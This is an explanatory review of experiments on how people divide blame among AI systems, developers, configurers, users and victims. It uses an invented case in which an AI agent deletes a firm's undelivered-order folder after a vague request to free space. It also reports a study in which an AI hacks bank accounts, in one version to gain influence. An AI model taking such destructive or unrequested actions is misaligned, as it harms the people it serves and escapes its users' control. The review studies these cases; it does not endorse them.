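# How people assign blame between AI systems, the people who configure them, and themselves after failures

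## What kinds of blame are there, and who can bear them?

When an AI system causes harm or fails at a task, people rarely blame only one party. They may blame the software, the company that built it, whoever set it up, the person using it, or even the person who got hurt. Psychologists run experiments on how people divide this blame, and courts and companies have to divide it in real cases. The experiments draw on earlier research into how people blame each other, and on legal and philosophical terms that people tend to mix up in ordinary speech.

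An invented case helps distinguish the terms. A furniture wholesaler keeps its order records on a server rented from a hosting company. The hosting company offers its customers an AI agent, an AI system that takes actions, such as running commands, as well as producing text. An AI laboratory built and trained the model inside the agent. A consultancy set the agent up for server maintenance and wrote its system prompt (standing instructions that the user often cannot see). The consultancy also let the agent delete files without asking anyone, because the confirmation messages had annoyed people during the trial. The laboratory advises against this in its manual. Dana, a freelance bookkeeper who works for the wholesaler, finds the server full and tells the agent to "free up some space". The agent deletes a folder named "orders_old", which contains every order the wholesaler has yet to deliver.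 The wholesaler had never switched on the backups included in its contract.

The laboratory is the developer, and the consultancy is the configurer. The hosting company is the deployer, the organisation that offers or uses the system in its own name. Dana is the user, the wholesaler is the victim, and the agent is the sixth party.

In real cases, these roles seldom all belong to different parties. If the hosting company had written the system prompt, it would be both configurer and deployer. Someone who sets up an agent on her laptop and loses her own photographs is configurer, user and victim. Experiments can merge the roles too. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) told mock jurors that one corporation had both developed and deployed the system, reasoning that two such companies could settle their shares by contract. That is sensible for a study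 of tort law, but a participant who faults the corporation may be thinking of how it trained the model or of the missing confirmation step, and the resulting number doesn't distinguish between the two.

### Cause, blame and liability

Causal responsibility is the degree to which a party's action or omission brought about the outcome, whether or not it was wrong. Dana has a good deal of it, because the orders would have survived Monday if she had typed nothing that day. That does not mean she did anything wrong. Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, use the example of a traffic jam, which can make somebody late but is not an appropriate target for blame.

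Blame is the judgement that a party did wrong and deserves criticism for the outcome. People seem to distinguish it from causation when asked about both. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026), participants read about an AI system that hacked bank accounts after a user ordered it to make money that way. On scales from 0 to 100, they rated the AI 62 on average for causality and 47 for blame. They rated the user above 80 on both.

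Blame also differs from anger and from simply judging that something was wrong. Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe argue in *A Theory of Blame* (2014) that blame must be justified. A person can call an act wrong and decline to explain, but someone who publicly blames another person and cannot say why has broken a social rule. On their account, this is because public blame damages its target, so other people expect to hear the reasons for it.

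Liability is a legal duty to pay or be penalised for harm, and only a legal person (a human being or an organisation such as a company) can bear it. Liability can arise without blame. Alicke (2000), in *Culpable Control and the Psychology of Blame*, describes a food-plant manager who took every precaution but is still legally liable for tainted meat. This is called strict liability, and Nguyen and colleagues note that the European Union applies it to AI products released from 9 December 2026. Blame without liability is far more common, since selfishness and rudeness are usually legal.

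The agent in the invented case plainly has causal responsibility, but it has no liability because it cannot be a defendant or compensate anyone. Whether it can bear blame is disputed. For Malle and colleagues, a party is open to blame only if the broken norm applies to it by virtue of its role, and only if it can understand norms, remember them and adjust its behaviour on purpose. Infants don't meet these conditions, but groups can, so a consultancy can literally be blamed. Most philosophers think that machines don't meet them. Stuart and Kneer review the main accounts of what blaming is: making a negative moral judgement of someone or finding ill will in them, feeling resentment or indignation towards them, or trying to make them sorry. None fits software well. Yet they also cite experiments in which roughly 60 to 70% of participants were comfortable blaming artificial agents for breaking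 moral norms. The AI system therefore belongs on the list of parties that people may blame, whatever philosophers conclude.

### Two theories of how people reach blame

In Malle and colleagues' path model, an observer arrives at blame through a series of questions, each of which depends on the previous answer. The process starts when the observer notices an event that breaks a norm, in this case the loss of the wholesaler's orders. The observer then asks whether a person or group caused it. If lightning struck the server, the wholesaler may be furious but has nobody to blame. If somebody did cause the loss, the observer asks whether they did so intentionally, and the path splits according to the answer.

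If the observer thinks the party acted intentionally, they consider its reasons. Good reasons, such as self-defence, reduce blame to very little, and bad ones raise it to the maximum. If the observer thinks the event was unintentional, they ask whether the party should have prevented it (obligation) and whether it could have (capacity). Capacity means being able both to foresee the event and to stop it. The observer blames the party for an accident only if they find, or assume, both obligation and capacity.

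The evidence for this order is fairly good. Guglielmo and Malle let participants ask anything they liked about a bad event before judging it, and participants asked about cause first, then intention, then reasons, as predicted. Their questions about accidents fit the prediction less well. People often asked about preventability, but they also asked for background details and who else might have been involved. Monroe and Malle told participants that "Eric broke Monica's arm", which most people take for an accident, and then gave them a further fact. Participants took longer to revise their blame when they learned Eric's reason for doing it than when they learned whether he could have prevented it, as one would expect if they had to go back and reconsider whether he did it intentionally.

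Obligation is the weak part of the path model. Malle and colleagues admit that there is little direct evidence on it, because most experimenters write stories in which the obligation is beyond doubt. In AI cases the obligation is often in dispute, though Nguyen and colleagues' mock jurors mostly ranked the parties as the model predicts.

Alicke's culpable control model explains blame in terms of how much control a person had, and divides control into three links, each a matter of degree. Volitional behaviour control links mind to behaviour, and concerns whether the person freely chose to act as they did. Causal control links behaviour to consequence, and concerns how far the act produced the harm. Volitional outcome control links mind to consequence, and is high when the person wanted the harm and foresaw it. Alicke also describes process control, where people can be blamed for having given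 control away, as when a man locks himself out while an appliance is running and so cannot stop the fire.

Alicke's account so far covers much the same ground as the path model, but he adds a wish to blame. Observers react to an event and the people in it before they have finished weighing the evidence, and a negative reaction makes them want someone to blame. They may then exaggerate how much control the disliked party had, settle for weaker evidence, or look for facts that support the verdict. Alicke calls this blame validation. In one of his experiments, a homeowner shoots a presumed intruder. Some participants learned that the dead man was a violent burglar, others that he was the daughter's boyfriend, who had come to fetch clothes for a beach trip. Participants also rated how far various details had contributed to the shooting, such as the homeowner's two beers and bad mood. They gave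 these details more weight when the victim was the boyfriend, although the details were the same in both versions. The causal ratings did not statistically explain the blame, and they look more like a justification that participants supplied afterwards.

Malle and colleagues accept that emotion and motive play a part, but they resist the stronger claim that a desire to blame generally distorts the judgement. They point out that early findings linking worse outcomes to more blame proved hard to replicate, and they expect the demand for a warrant to keep private judgements fairly close to the facts. Suppose an observer of the invented case despises the laboratory, but its conduct stays exactly as described. On the path model, dislike can raise the blame only by changing the answer to one of the questions, such as whether the laboratory could have foreseen the deletion. On Alicke's model, it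 can also raise the blame directly.

### The invented case, party by party

Here is how the path model's questions come out for the lost orders. The answers are debatable, and the debatable ones matter most.

| Party | Caused the loss? | Intended it? | Should have prevented it? | Could have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer (laboratory) | Yes, by training a model that deletes on thin evidence | No | In part; it did warn configurers | In part, by further training or a built-in confirmation step |
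| Configurer (consultancy) | Yes, by allowing deletion without confirmation | No | Yes; safe set-up was its job | Yes, with one setting |
| Deployer (hosting company) | Yes, by offering the agent | No | Yes, as a duty to paying customers | Yes, by testing the agent first |
| User (Dana) | Yes, by making the request | No | Doubtful; nobody had put her in charge of the server | Only if she knew that the agent could delete unasked |
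| AI agent | Yes, directly | It selected the folder, but not in order to lose live orders | Disputed | It could have opened the folder; whether that is capacity in the moral sense is disputed |
| Victim (wholesaler) | Yes, by leaving backups off | No | Yes, for its own sake | Yes |

The consultancy is blameworthy in this analysis, as one would hope. The last row is more awkward, because the wholesaler suffered the harm but also meets every condition for blame over an accident. The path model therefore predicts that observers will put some of the blame on the wholesaler. Nguyen and colleagues designed a similar scenario, in which a shop owner shares a server with a neighbour whose AI system deletes the shop's records. In their design, the neighbour and the AI company could each have prevented the loss but had no obligation to do so. Only the shop owner, who managed the server and had skipped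 the backups, had both the obligation and the capacity.

Blame also depends a lot on which event the observer is judging. Nobody at the consultancy meant to lose the orders, so an observer judging the loss follows the unintentional path. But somebody there removed the confirmation step on purpose. An observer who treats the removal as the offence will ask about reasons instead, and sparing people some annoying messages is a poor reason. The consultancy is also a natural case of process control in Alicke's sense. It had no control over the system that Monday because it had given up the chance to have any.

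### Gaps, crumple zones and self-serving bias

A responsibility gap is a harm for which no human seems to have had enough control or knowledge to be fairly blamed. Andreas Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that machines that keep learning after they leave the factory create such gaps. In one of his examples, an adaptive lift whose behaviour the manufacturer can no longer predict strands an executive on the 34th floor and makes him miss a meeting. Philosophers still dispute how common these cases are. According to *In the loop, out of sync*, a 2026 conference abstract, one camp holds that familiar standards of negligence and recklessness cover the vast majority of them. An article on AIhub makes a similar argument about an agent that deletes a firm's live systems, noting that a human defined the permissions, designed the training and authorised the deployment. This view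 seems right in Dana's case. Anyone could have predicted that an agent free to delete files would eventually delete the wrong ones, even if nobody could have predicted that it would pick this folder.

A moral crumple zone is a human operator who absorbs blame for a system over which that person had little control. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, took the idea from several high-profile accidents with automated systems and the press coverage that followed. Unlike a car's crumple zone, which protects the driver, a moral crumple zone protects the technology at the expense of the nearest operator, as the ethnographers' organisation EPIC explains. If the hosting company announced that "a user instructed the agent to remove files", it could make Dana a moral crumple zone.

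Self-serving bias is the tendency to take credit for success and blame failure on someone or something else. Guilt may be one motive for it, though probably not the only one. *A dual-motive model of scapegoating* (2012) distinguishes shifting blame to relieve guilt from shifting it to regain a sense of control. Only people with a stake in who is blamed can have this bias, which includes Dana and the consultancy but not a stranger who reads about the wholesaler in an experiment.

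### How researchers measure blame

Most of the evidence comes from vignette experiments, in which participants read a short invented case and rate the parties in it. Researchers collect the ratings in two ways, and the choice affects what they can find.

Some studies have participants rate each party on a separate scale. Carro and Lagnado used a scale of 0 to 100, and *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) used a seven-point scale for the AI system, its developer and its user. Other studies have participants divide a fixed 100% among the parties. Nguyen and colleagues did this with the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI system, after teaching participants a simplified legal idea of fault: a careful party would not have acted this way, the harm would probably not have happened without that conduct, and an observer could have foreseen it. This approach suits a study of juries, who sometimes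 have to divide fault in percentages, but it also means that the figures measure something closer to legal fault than to everyday blame.

Separate ratings of responsibility need not add up to 100%. *When AI Fails, Who Do We Blame?* (Schoenherr and Thomson, 2024) reports two experiments in which university students read about automation failures and rated the responsibility of operators, developers and the AI. The ratings summed to more than 100%. Schoenherr and Thomson take this as a sign that the students were not being wholly rational, which seems harsh. If two people together push a stolen car off a cliff, each can deserve full blame. Under the path model, too, observers judge each party separately, and their judgments need not add up to a fixed total.

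Blame ratings on separate scales therefore cannot be compared directly with shares of a fixed total. In Carro and Lagnado's first experiment, 50 people read about a user who asks an AI system to make money, and the system decides on its own to hack bank accounts. Mean blame was 78.4 for the AI and 45 for the user, or about 64 and 36 as shares of 100. If participants also rated a developer at 60 and left their other ratings unchanged, the AI's share would fall to 43 and the user's to 25. A reader who saw only the shares might wrongly conclude that mentioning the developer had made participants blame the AI and the user less.

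Another drawback of a fixed total, relevant to responsibility gaps, is that participants must assign all 100 points, so they cannot answer that nobody deserves much blame. Separate scales let them rate every party near zero.

Answers also depend on whether participants are asked about blame or responsibility. Malle and colleagues leave the word "responsibility" out of their theory, calling it "hopelessly equivocal", because researchers have used it to mean causing an event, intending it, having a duty to prevent it, and being to blame for it. What a person intended or could foresee also affects ratings of responsibility less than ratings of blame. If participants are asked how responsible Dana was, one may answer that she typed the request and another that she did nothing wrong.

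## Is an AI system blamed more or less than a person who does the same thing?

Some experimenters have found that people blame machines more than humans for the same mistake, some have found that people blame them less, and some have found no difference. Nguyen and colleagues remark that the direction depends on the comparison. In some experiments, one group of participants reads about a human who causes harm and another group reads the same story with a machine in the human's place, so the machine is compared with a person in the same position. In others, a human and a machine appear in one story and each participant rates both, so the machine is compared with a person who has often done something quite different.

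### A machine in the human's place

*Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021) used the first design to study car crashes. Each of 198 participants read six stories in which a driver's mistake led to a crash. For each participant, the driver was always human or always an automated vehicle, and the situations were all simple or all complex. A second study, in which 317 participants each read five stories, added novel situations, such as one where the only way past a stationary vehicle is to cross the central line illegally. In both studies, participants blamed the automated vehicle more than the human driver, although the second study's result for simple situations was inconclusive.

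Franklin and colleagues acknowledge that the difference was small. The difficulty of the situation mattered far more. In the second study, human and AI drivers received average blame ratings of about 73 out of 100 for mistakes in simple situations, 61 in novel ones and 47 in complex ones. People were not more lenient toward the AI in novel situations, even though software tends to struggle in them.

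Observers tend to blame a skilled person more for failing, so Franklin and colleagues considered whether people blame machines more because they expect more of them. But participants thought the machine slightly more likely than the human to make a mistake. Participants who trusted automated vehicles more did blame them more, which fits this explanation, but trust accounted for less than 3% of the variation in blame. People may instead hold machines to a higher standard regardless of what they expect of them.

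A larger experiment suggests a more ordinary explanation, that participants guess at whatever the story leaves out. In *Are autonomous vehicles blamed differently?*, Stojilović, Franklin and colleagues (2024) told 2,647 people about a collision at a busy intersection. Either a taxi driver or a self-driving car hit another car and injured the person in it. The first description didn't make clear what had gone wrong, and participants blamed the self-driving car slightly more (64.0 against 59.8). They then learned whether the driver had wanted the crash, had caused it intentionally, could have foreseen it, was good at driving and had tried to prevent it. By the end, they blamed both kinds of driver more than before, and the difference between the two had disappeared.

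So the extra blame may have been for what people assumed about the car. A difference of four points may also have been hard to detect beside facts that affected blame much more, since about half of the participants learned that the driver had crashed on purpose.

People's assumptions can also lead them to blame the machine less. Stojilović and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which participants blamed automated cars more than human drivers in five of six accidents. In the exception, a car passed a stopped bus and hit pedestrians crossing in front of the bus. The experimenters suggested that only a human could have known that a stopped bus often means people in the road. In the path model's terms, participants thought the human had the capacity to prevent the accident and the car did not.

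In a study that didn't involve driving, Stuart and Kneer found that people blamed a robot slightly less than a human. Their 513 American participants read about "Jarvis", who manages a company's potato fields and uses a new fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Jarvis was a human employee, a subcontracting company, or a robot that can make its own decisions, and either knew about the pollution or did not. In some versions a dry season left many people seriously ill, and in others heavy rain diluted the fertiliser and nobody was harmed. Each participant read one of the twelve combinations.

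Participants thought the action equally wrong whether Jarvis was a human, a company or a robot. They blamed the human and the company about equally and the robot somewhat less, but blame depended much more on whether Jarvis knew about the pollution.

The robot was blamed less than a human mainly when people had fallen ill. Participants blamed the robot less when the pollution hurt people than when it did not, whereas humans usually get more blame for worse outcomes. Stuart and Kneer suggest that observers look for a human who can answer for the harm when there is any, and feel free to blame the robot when there is none. Support for this explanation is thin, because the drop in blame was barely statistically significant when the robot knew about the pollution (p = 0.047) and not significant when it didn't.

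In *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023) found the opposite among Chinese undergraduates. In their first experiment, 195 students read about a runaway trolley heading for five people. Either a railway worker or an AI program could divert it on to a side track, where it would kill one person instead. The students rated the AI program's blame at 44.0 and the railway worker's at 31.6, and it made no difference whether the trolley had been diverted. As in the fertiliser experiment, the kind of agent did not change how wrong participants thought the act was. In a second experiment, saving the five meant pushing someone off a footbridge. The students' judgments then depended on whether the agent pushed, and the kind of agent made no detectable difference.

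### A human and a machine in the same story

Awad and Levine (2020), in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, used stories about cars with two drivers. The primary driver steered, and the secondary driver monitored and could override. Sometimes the human steered and the machine monitored, as in Toyota's Guardian system, and sometimes the machine steered and the human monitored, as in Tesla's Autopilot. Every story ended with a pedestrian's death. In some, the primary driver was on a safe course and the secondary driver swerved into the pedestrian. In others, the primary driver headed for the pedestrian and the secondary driver failed to step in.

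When only the secondary driver had made a mistake, participants put most of the blame on that driver. In the first two studies, it made little difference whether that driver was the human or the machine. When both drivers had made mistakes, participants blamed the human more. In each of these two studies, the gap was about 17 points out of 100 on ratings that combine blame with causal responsibility.

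Participants seem to have blamed the machine less because a human was in the car. In the second study, they gave a rating of 75.6 to a machine that drove alone, 59.5 to a machine that drove with a human monitoring it, and 48.5 to a machine that monitored a human driver. The first study shows that a second driver is not enough to produce this effect. A machine that shared the car with another machine got 68, while a machine that shared it with a human got 57 as primary driver and 53 as secondary driver.

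Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, wrote stories about driving, medicine or military operations in which a human and a machine each act autonomously, with neither supervising the other. Each may break or respect a norm. In the first two of three studies, with 628 participants combined, people blamed whoever broke a norm more than whoever respected one, and the effect was no different for machines. In the third study, the more people blamed one party, the less they blamed the other, whichever of them was human.

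If both sets of results hold, supervision may explain the difference between them. People who read about a shared car may assume that the human is ultimately in charge, even when the story gives the machine the job of monitoring. Consistent with this, Arnestad, Meyers and colleagues found in *The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes* that observers blame a person more for an AI's mistake if they know the person could have taken control, as the human in a shared car nearly always could have. Work teams may be similar, since in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) participants held a person more responsible for a bad outcome when the teammate was an AI than when it was another human.

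Meier and colleagues may also have missed a small difference. When Awad and Levine repeated their experiment on a nationally representative sample of 2,000 Americans, the human–machine gap was only 2.6 points, which a few hundred participants would probably be too few to detect.

### Who decided to hack the bank?

In the driving stories, nobody tells the driver to hit the pedestrian. But a person usually gives an AI agent an instruction and the agent decides how to carry it out, so either of them may have chosen the harmful part. Carro and Lagnado varied who chose it in their bank-hacking experiments.

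In the first, already described, a user called Henry Brown makes a vague request for money and the AI decides on its own to hack bank accounts. Participants blamed the AI more than Brown (about 78 out of 100 against 45) and thought it better able to foresee the losses (68 against 38). When Carro and Lagnado asked for explanations, about a quarter of the answers mentioned intention or foresight, a fifth mentioned autonomy, and slightly fewer mentioned breaking a norm.

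The second experiment had about 160 participants and three versions of the story. In the first, Brown explicitly orders the AI to hack into accounts at a named bank. The second repeats the vague request. In the third, Brown makes no request and only tells the AI about his political projects and his hope of funding a campaign. The AI concludes that money would increase its own influence and starts hacking. Mean blame for the AI was 47 when Brown ordered the hacking, 74 when he made the vague request and 73 when he made no request. Mean blame for Brown was 87, 50 and 49, in the same order.

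Participants therefore cared a lot about whether the AI had chosen the means, but not about whether it had also chosen the goal. This is odd, because an AI that robs a bank to gain influence is far more autonomous, and more alarming, than one that misreads a request. Brown's average rating of 49 in the last version is also odd, since he had only talked about politics. Ratings of him varied widely, probably because some participants thought him nearly innocent and others did not.

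In the third experiment, Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles for another 160 participants, so that the AI gave the instruction and Brown did the hacking. In one version the AI told him to infiltrate the bank, and in the other it told him only to generate money quickly and he decided to hack. Together, the second and third experiments give a blame rating for a human and an AI in each role.

| Role in the story | Blame when a human has the role | Blame when an AI has the role |
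|---|---|---|
| Orders the hacking | 86.8 | 57.3 |
| Hacks the bank under orders | 87.1 | 47.5 |
| Asks only for money | 49.7 | 25.9 |
| Decides to hack, after a request for money | 93.9 | 73.8 |

Participants blamed the human more than the AI in every role. In the first experiment, the AI got more blame than Brown because it had robbed a bank and he hadn't, so that result doesn't show that people judge an AI more harshly than a person who does the same thing. When Brown made the same decision himself, he got about 20 points more blame than the AI.

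The comparison has two weaknesses. Carro and Lagnado recruited participants for the two experiments separately instead of randomly assigning them to read about a human or an AI in each role, and the later group was about seven years older on average. The swapped story is also odd, because the AI wants the money for its own political campaign. Some participants may have found it hard to believe that such an AI would instigate a crime, which could have lowered its ratings. Neither problem seems likely to explain gaps of 20 to 40 points in all four roles.

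The gap between the human and the AI is largest when they hack the bank because somebody told them to. Carro and Lagnado attribute this to participants seeing the AI as having little freedom to refuse. Alicke calls this kind of freedom volitional behaviour control. People infer that a human who obeys an order to hack a bank was willing to do it, but they may see an AI that obeys the same order as more like a tool. Earlier research on pairs of humans fits this account, because participants thought the person who carried out an order was more of a cause than the person who gave it.

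This is still an inference, because Carro and Lagnado did not ask participants whether the AI could have refused. The foresight ratings also suggest that participants were not reasoning purely from the facts. They rated the AI's ability to foresee the losses at 52 when Brown ordered the hacking and 69 when the AI decided to hack by itself. Yet an AI ordered to infiltrate a bank has at least as much reason to expect the bank to be hacked. Participants may have thought of the AI under orders as a mere tool that foresees nothing, or they may have first decided how much to blame it and then adjusted their foresight ratings to match, as Alicke's model predicts.

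The assumption that an AI must obey is also increasingly wrong. Many AI assistants refuse requests to commit crimes, and a participant who knew this might blame an AI more for complying.

### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in who chose the harmful act. People blame the human more if the human chose the act and the AI carried it out, but they blame the AI more if it chose the act after an innocent request. Both results are compatible with people blaming an AI less than a human in the same role.

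The number of parties at fault also matters. When only one party did something wrong, participants in both the shared-car experiments and those of Meier and colleagues mostly blamed that party, and whether it was a human or a machine made little difference. In the shared-car experiments, participants blamed the human and the machine differently when both drivers had failed.

The choice of design also matters because people who read about harm look for somebody to blame, and they may blame a machine if the experimenter offers them nobody else. *The Double Standard of Ownership*, which reports experiments on blame between those in authority and their subordinates, notes that its participants always judged both parties and might have blamed each more if asked about only one. Franklin and colleagues asked participants to rate only the driver. In Awad and Levine's experiment, the machine that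 drove alone got a higher rating than the one that shared the car with a human, as one would expect if people blame machines partly because they have no better candidate.

In the invented case of the furniture wholesaler, Dana asked the agent to free up some space, and it chose to delete the orders. These results suggest that observers who considered only Dana and the agent would probably blame the agent more than Dana, but less than they would blame a human technician who deleted the same folder after the same request.

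### Conflicts that remain

None of this explains why Chinese students blamed an AI program more than a railway worker while Americans blamed a robot less than a farm employee. Both experiments asked separate groups about a human or a machine, and in both the agent chose its own action. Missing details don't obviously explain the difference either, because the trolley story describes the agent's options and what it did. The two experiments differ in country, kind of harm and whether the machine had a body, and nobody seems to have varied these one at a time.

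Trolley experiments also conflict with each other. Stuart and Kneer review earlier experiments in which participants blamed humans more than robots for diverting the trolley, and robots more than humans for failing to divert it. But Zhang and colleagues found that participants blamed AI more than humans whether or not it diverted the trolley. People may expect a machine to sacrifice one person to save five, which would explain the earlier results but not those of Zhang and colleagues.

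Freedom to refuse, or the lack of it, can also be used to explain both more blame and less. In *Permissibility, Moral Emotions, and Perceived Moral Agency in Autonomous Driving Dilemmas*, participants saw less moral agency in an AI driver than in a human one. The paper suggests that people who think an AI can only do what its programming dictates may condemn it more strongly for its moral decisions. Carro and Lagnado infer that much the same belief lowers blame. The explanation needs a direct test in which some participants read that the AI could have refused and others read that it could not.

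It is unclear what people mean when they blame a machine. Awad and Levine asked some participants about the car and others about the company that made it, and the ratings were similar. Participants who blamed the car may have been thinking of the manufacturer. Or they may have meant only that the car caused the harm, as one might blame a forest fire for driving people from their homes.

The size of these effects is even less certain than their direction. Awad and Levine presented the same newspaper-style story to two groups in early 2019. Among 375 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, the human got 10.7 points more blame than the machine. In the representative sample, the gap was 2.6 points. The set-up was otherwise the same, so the difference presumably comes from who took part or from chance. Franklin and colleagues also recruited through Mechanical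 Turk, as did Stuart and Kneer, while Carro and Lagnado recruited participants in Britain and the United States through Prolific, a similar site. Their gaps might also shrink in a representative sample, and nobody knows how people in most of the world would answer.

The participants were also judging invented events, with the facts supplied and nothing at stake. News of a real crash comes with distressing details, partial information and other people's opinions. Awad and Levine argue that using invented events matters less for judgments of strangers than for predictions of one's own behaviour, which is plausible. Franklin and colleagues suggest that press coverage and social influence would magnify the small difference they found, but they have no data on this.

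The driving experiments are old as well. Awad and Levine collected their data between 2016 and 2019 and asked participants to imagine a car that either kept to its course or swerved. The car took no written instructions, could not refuse a request and did not choose among many ways of carrying one out. Carro and Lagnado's hacking AI is much closer to the agents people now use, but it appears in a single story about a spectacular crime. Few experiments have tested how people divide the blame when an agent botches an ordinary task, such as clearing space on a server.

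## Does seeing an AI as humanlike take blame off people?

When Stanford Medical Center chose which staff would get COVID-19 vaccines first in 2020, only 7 of its more than 1,300 resident physicians received doses, while some administrators and people working remotely made the list. Managers apologised and blamed the oversight on "very complex algorithms", and some protesting doctors chanted "Algorithm sucks". Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, uses the incident to introduce the worry that people who blame a machine may let off those in charge of it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) raises the possibility that companies will evade blame by attributing failures to their AI "agent".

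The scapegoat hypothesis is that when people see more of a mind in an AI, they blame it more and then blame the company behind it less. But people could blame the AI more without blaming the company less, since blame need not add up to a fixed total.

Psychologists use the term "mind perception" for seeing a mind in something, and they usually measure two parts of it. Agency is how capable people think the thing is of planning and acting, and experience is how capable they think it is of feeling. For example, Joo asked people whether an AI could make intentional decisions and whether it could feel emotions.

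### Blame for the AI

In Joo's first study, 180 people each read three of five stories based on real incidents, including one in which a photo app labels pictures of a man's African American friends as gorillas. They rated how much of a mind the AI seemed to have on a seven-point scale and divided 100% of the responsibility among the AI, the programmer, the company and the government. For each extra point on the mind scale, participants assigned the AI about 3.8 percentage points more responsibility. But the AI's average share was only 7.8%, and participants saw little mind in any of these systems.

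That result is a correlation, so in the next two studies Joo varied how humanlike the AI sounded. In the second, 163 people read about an AI that either put high-status staff first in the queue for vaccines or censored important news. One version described the AI as just a program, and the other described it as Tay, a tall man of 30 who likes coffee, has a dog and whose favourite film is Star Wars. Participants rated Tay's fault at 3.03 out of 7 and the plain program's at 2.36. In the third study, 101 people read about an AI that showed violent videos to a three-year-old. They gave it 10.2% of the responsibility when it was described as "Tony", who plays the guitar, and 5.8% when it had no name.

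Joo therefore found the first effect three times, although the evidence from the third study is weak (p = 0.04 on a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction). Besides a personality, the story gave Tony "situational awareness" and the ability to make intentional decisions, which the nameless AI lacked. Under the path model, intention is a good reason to blame someone more. Tay, the vaccine program, was described as having a dog and a taste in films but neither of those abilities, so the second study is a better test of whether a humanlike personality alone increases blame.

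In all these stories the AI has plainly done something wrong, but seeing a capable mind in a machine may have the opposite effect if nobody knows who failed. Kawai, Miyake and colleagues (2023), in *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots*, had 48 Japanese participants play a ten-round game for money against a woman, a small robot and a computer in turn. In each round, both players chose either to ask for more money or to leave it to the other, and they earned something only if they chose differently. The experimenters had falsely told participants that people usually won 500 yen, and everyone won less. Participants then rated how responsible they and their partner were for the shortfall.

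Participants who saw more agency in the robot held it less responsible compared with themselves (r = −0.43), while those who saw more experience in it held it more responsible (r = 0.34). Neither correlation was significant for the computer. Kawai and colleagues suggest that participants thought a clever robot was unlikely to have caused a poor result, so they attributed it to their own choices. The sample is small, and Kawai and colleagues warn that Japanese people tend to blame themselves for failures. But the explanation makes sense, and many failures with office software also have unclear causes.

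The first claim thus holds best when the AI's part in the harm is clear, and even then the effect may be small. In Nguyen and colleagues' study, how much of a mind mock jurors saw in the AI was only weakly linked to how they assigned fault.

### Blame for the company

Joo's first study seems to support the second claim too, but it does not show that anyone blamed the company less. Each extra point of mind perception was associated with about 3 percentage points less responsibility for the company, and with no reliable change for the programmer or the government. Because the shares had to add up to a fixed total, any increase in the AI's share had to reduce someone else's, and it mostly reduced the company's.

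The second study is a fairer test, because participants rated each party's fault on its own scale.

| Party | Fault with a humanlike AI (1–7) | Fault with a plain AI (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 3.03 | 2.36 |
| Programmer | 6.13 | 5.78 |
| Company | 6.04 | 5.63 |
| Government | 5.23 | 5.02 |

All three human parties got slightly more blame when the AI was humanlike, though none of the differences is statistically significant. Joo treats the study as a failure to find scapegoating, but the result is stronger evidence against the hypothesis than that suggests. The 95% confidence interval for the company runs from a fall of 0.04 points to a rise of 0.83, which nearly rules out a fall.

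In the third study, Joo returned to a fixed total, and the company's share of the blame fell again, from 29.5% to 23.2%. The drop is barely significant on a one-tailed test (p = 0.045) and would not be significant on the usual two-tailed test (p of about 0.09). Even with Tony in the story, the company got more than twice his share. Joo suggests that participants in the second study found it harder to distinguish the parties' roles when rating them on separate scales, but advises caution because the finding depends on the measure. A simpler explanation is that the fixed total produced the fall.

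Interviews also suggest that people who fault an AI still fault humans. In *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* (2025), participants considered scenes in which an AI behaved badly towards someone. They often criticised that person too, for not understanding the system's limits or for arguing with it instead of walking away. Others held the programmer or developer guilty, whom they saw as the cause of anything the technology does.

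An earlier experiment that Nguyen and colleagues summarise is less reassuring. Participants read stories based on publicised AI failures. When the AI had broken a moral rule, they judged its actions to be more wrong, but not those of its users, its programmers or the organisation. The violation therefore added no blame for the people involved, though it may not have reduced the blame they already had.

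### Blame that moves from one person to another

In 2018 the auction house Christie's sold a computer-generated portrait, *Edmond de Belamy*, for $432,500, and described it publicly as "not the product of a human mind". The money went to Obvious, a Paris art collective. Robbie Barrat, a 19-year-old who had written and shared code that Obvious apparently reused, got nothing. In *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, Epstein, Levine and colleagues (2020) studied whether describing AI art this way affects how people treat the humans involved.

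Participants read about an artist who trained an AI system on existing paintings, a technologist who wrote the learning algorithm, a curator who picked the final work and a crowd who supplied the training images. Some read a version that described the AI as the artist's tool, while others read one that described it as an artist in its own right. The picture either sold at a prestigious auction or broke copyright law and incurred a fine.

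Participants who read about an AI artist held the AI more responsible and the human artist less, as the scapegoat hypothesis predicts. But they also held the technologist more responsible, and gave the technologist a larger share when dividing a $400,000 award or fine among the humans. Whether the outcome was good or bad made no detectable difference. The responsibility ratings did not have to add up to a fixed total, so rating the AI and the technologist higher did not require rating the artist lower.

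The artist in this story both configures and uses the AI, and the technologist is the nearest thing to a developer. Calling the AI an agent therefore shifted responsibility from the person who ran the system to the person who made it possible. This fits the small rises for the programmer and the company in Joo's second study, though those may not mean much. It is also a reasonable inference from the story, since if a machine did most of the work, whoever ran it did less and whoever designed it did more. Epstein and colleagues acknowledge that their two descriptions differed in what the AI did as well as in how human it sounded, and they could not separate the two.

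In the case of the lost furniture orders, people would probably blame Dana less and the laboratory more if they read "the agent decided to delete a folder" instead of "Dana deleted a folder with an AI tool". The change of wording might not help a company that both develops and deploys a system.

Responsibility can also shift when the AI is barely humanlike. In *Intelligence brings responsibility*, Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023) told 746 people about a driver at a junction in bad visibility as another car with right of way approaches. The driver's car has an AI warning system that is either on or off, and the driver either crashes or doesn't. In a follow-up, 194 people read the crash story with a mechanical warning device instead of the AI. Participants rated responsibility from −100 to 100. The table gives the average change in ratings when the device was on instead of off.

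| Device and outcome | Change for the driver | Change for the device |
|---|---|---|
| AI, crash | −28 | +47 |
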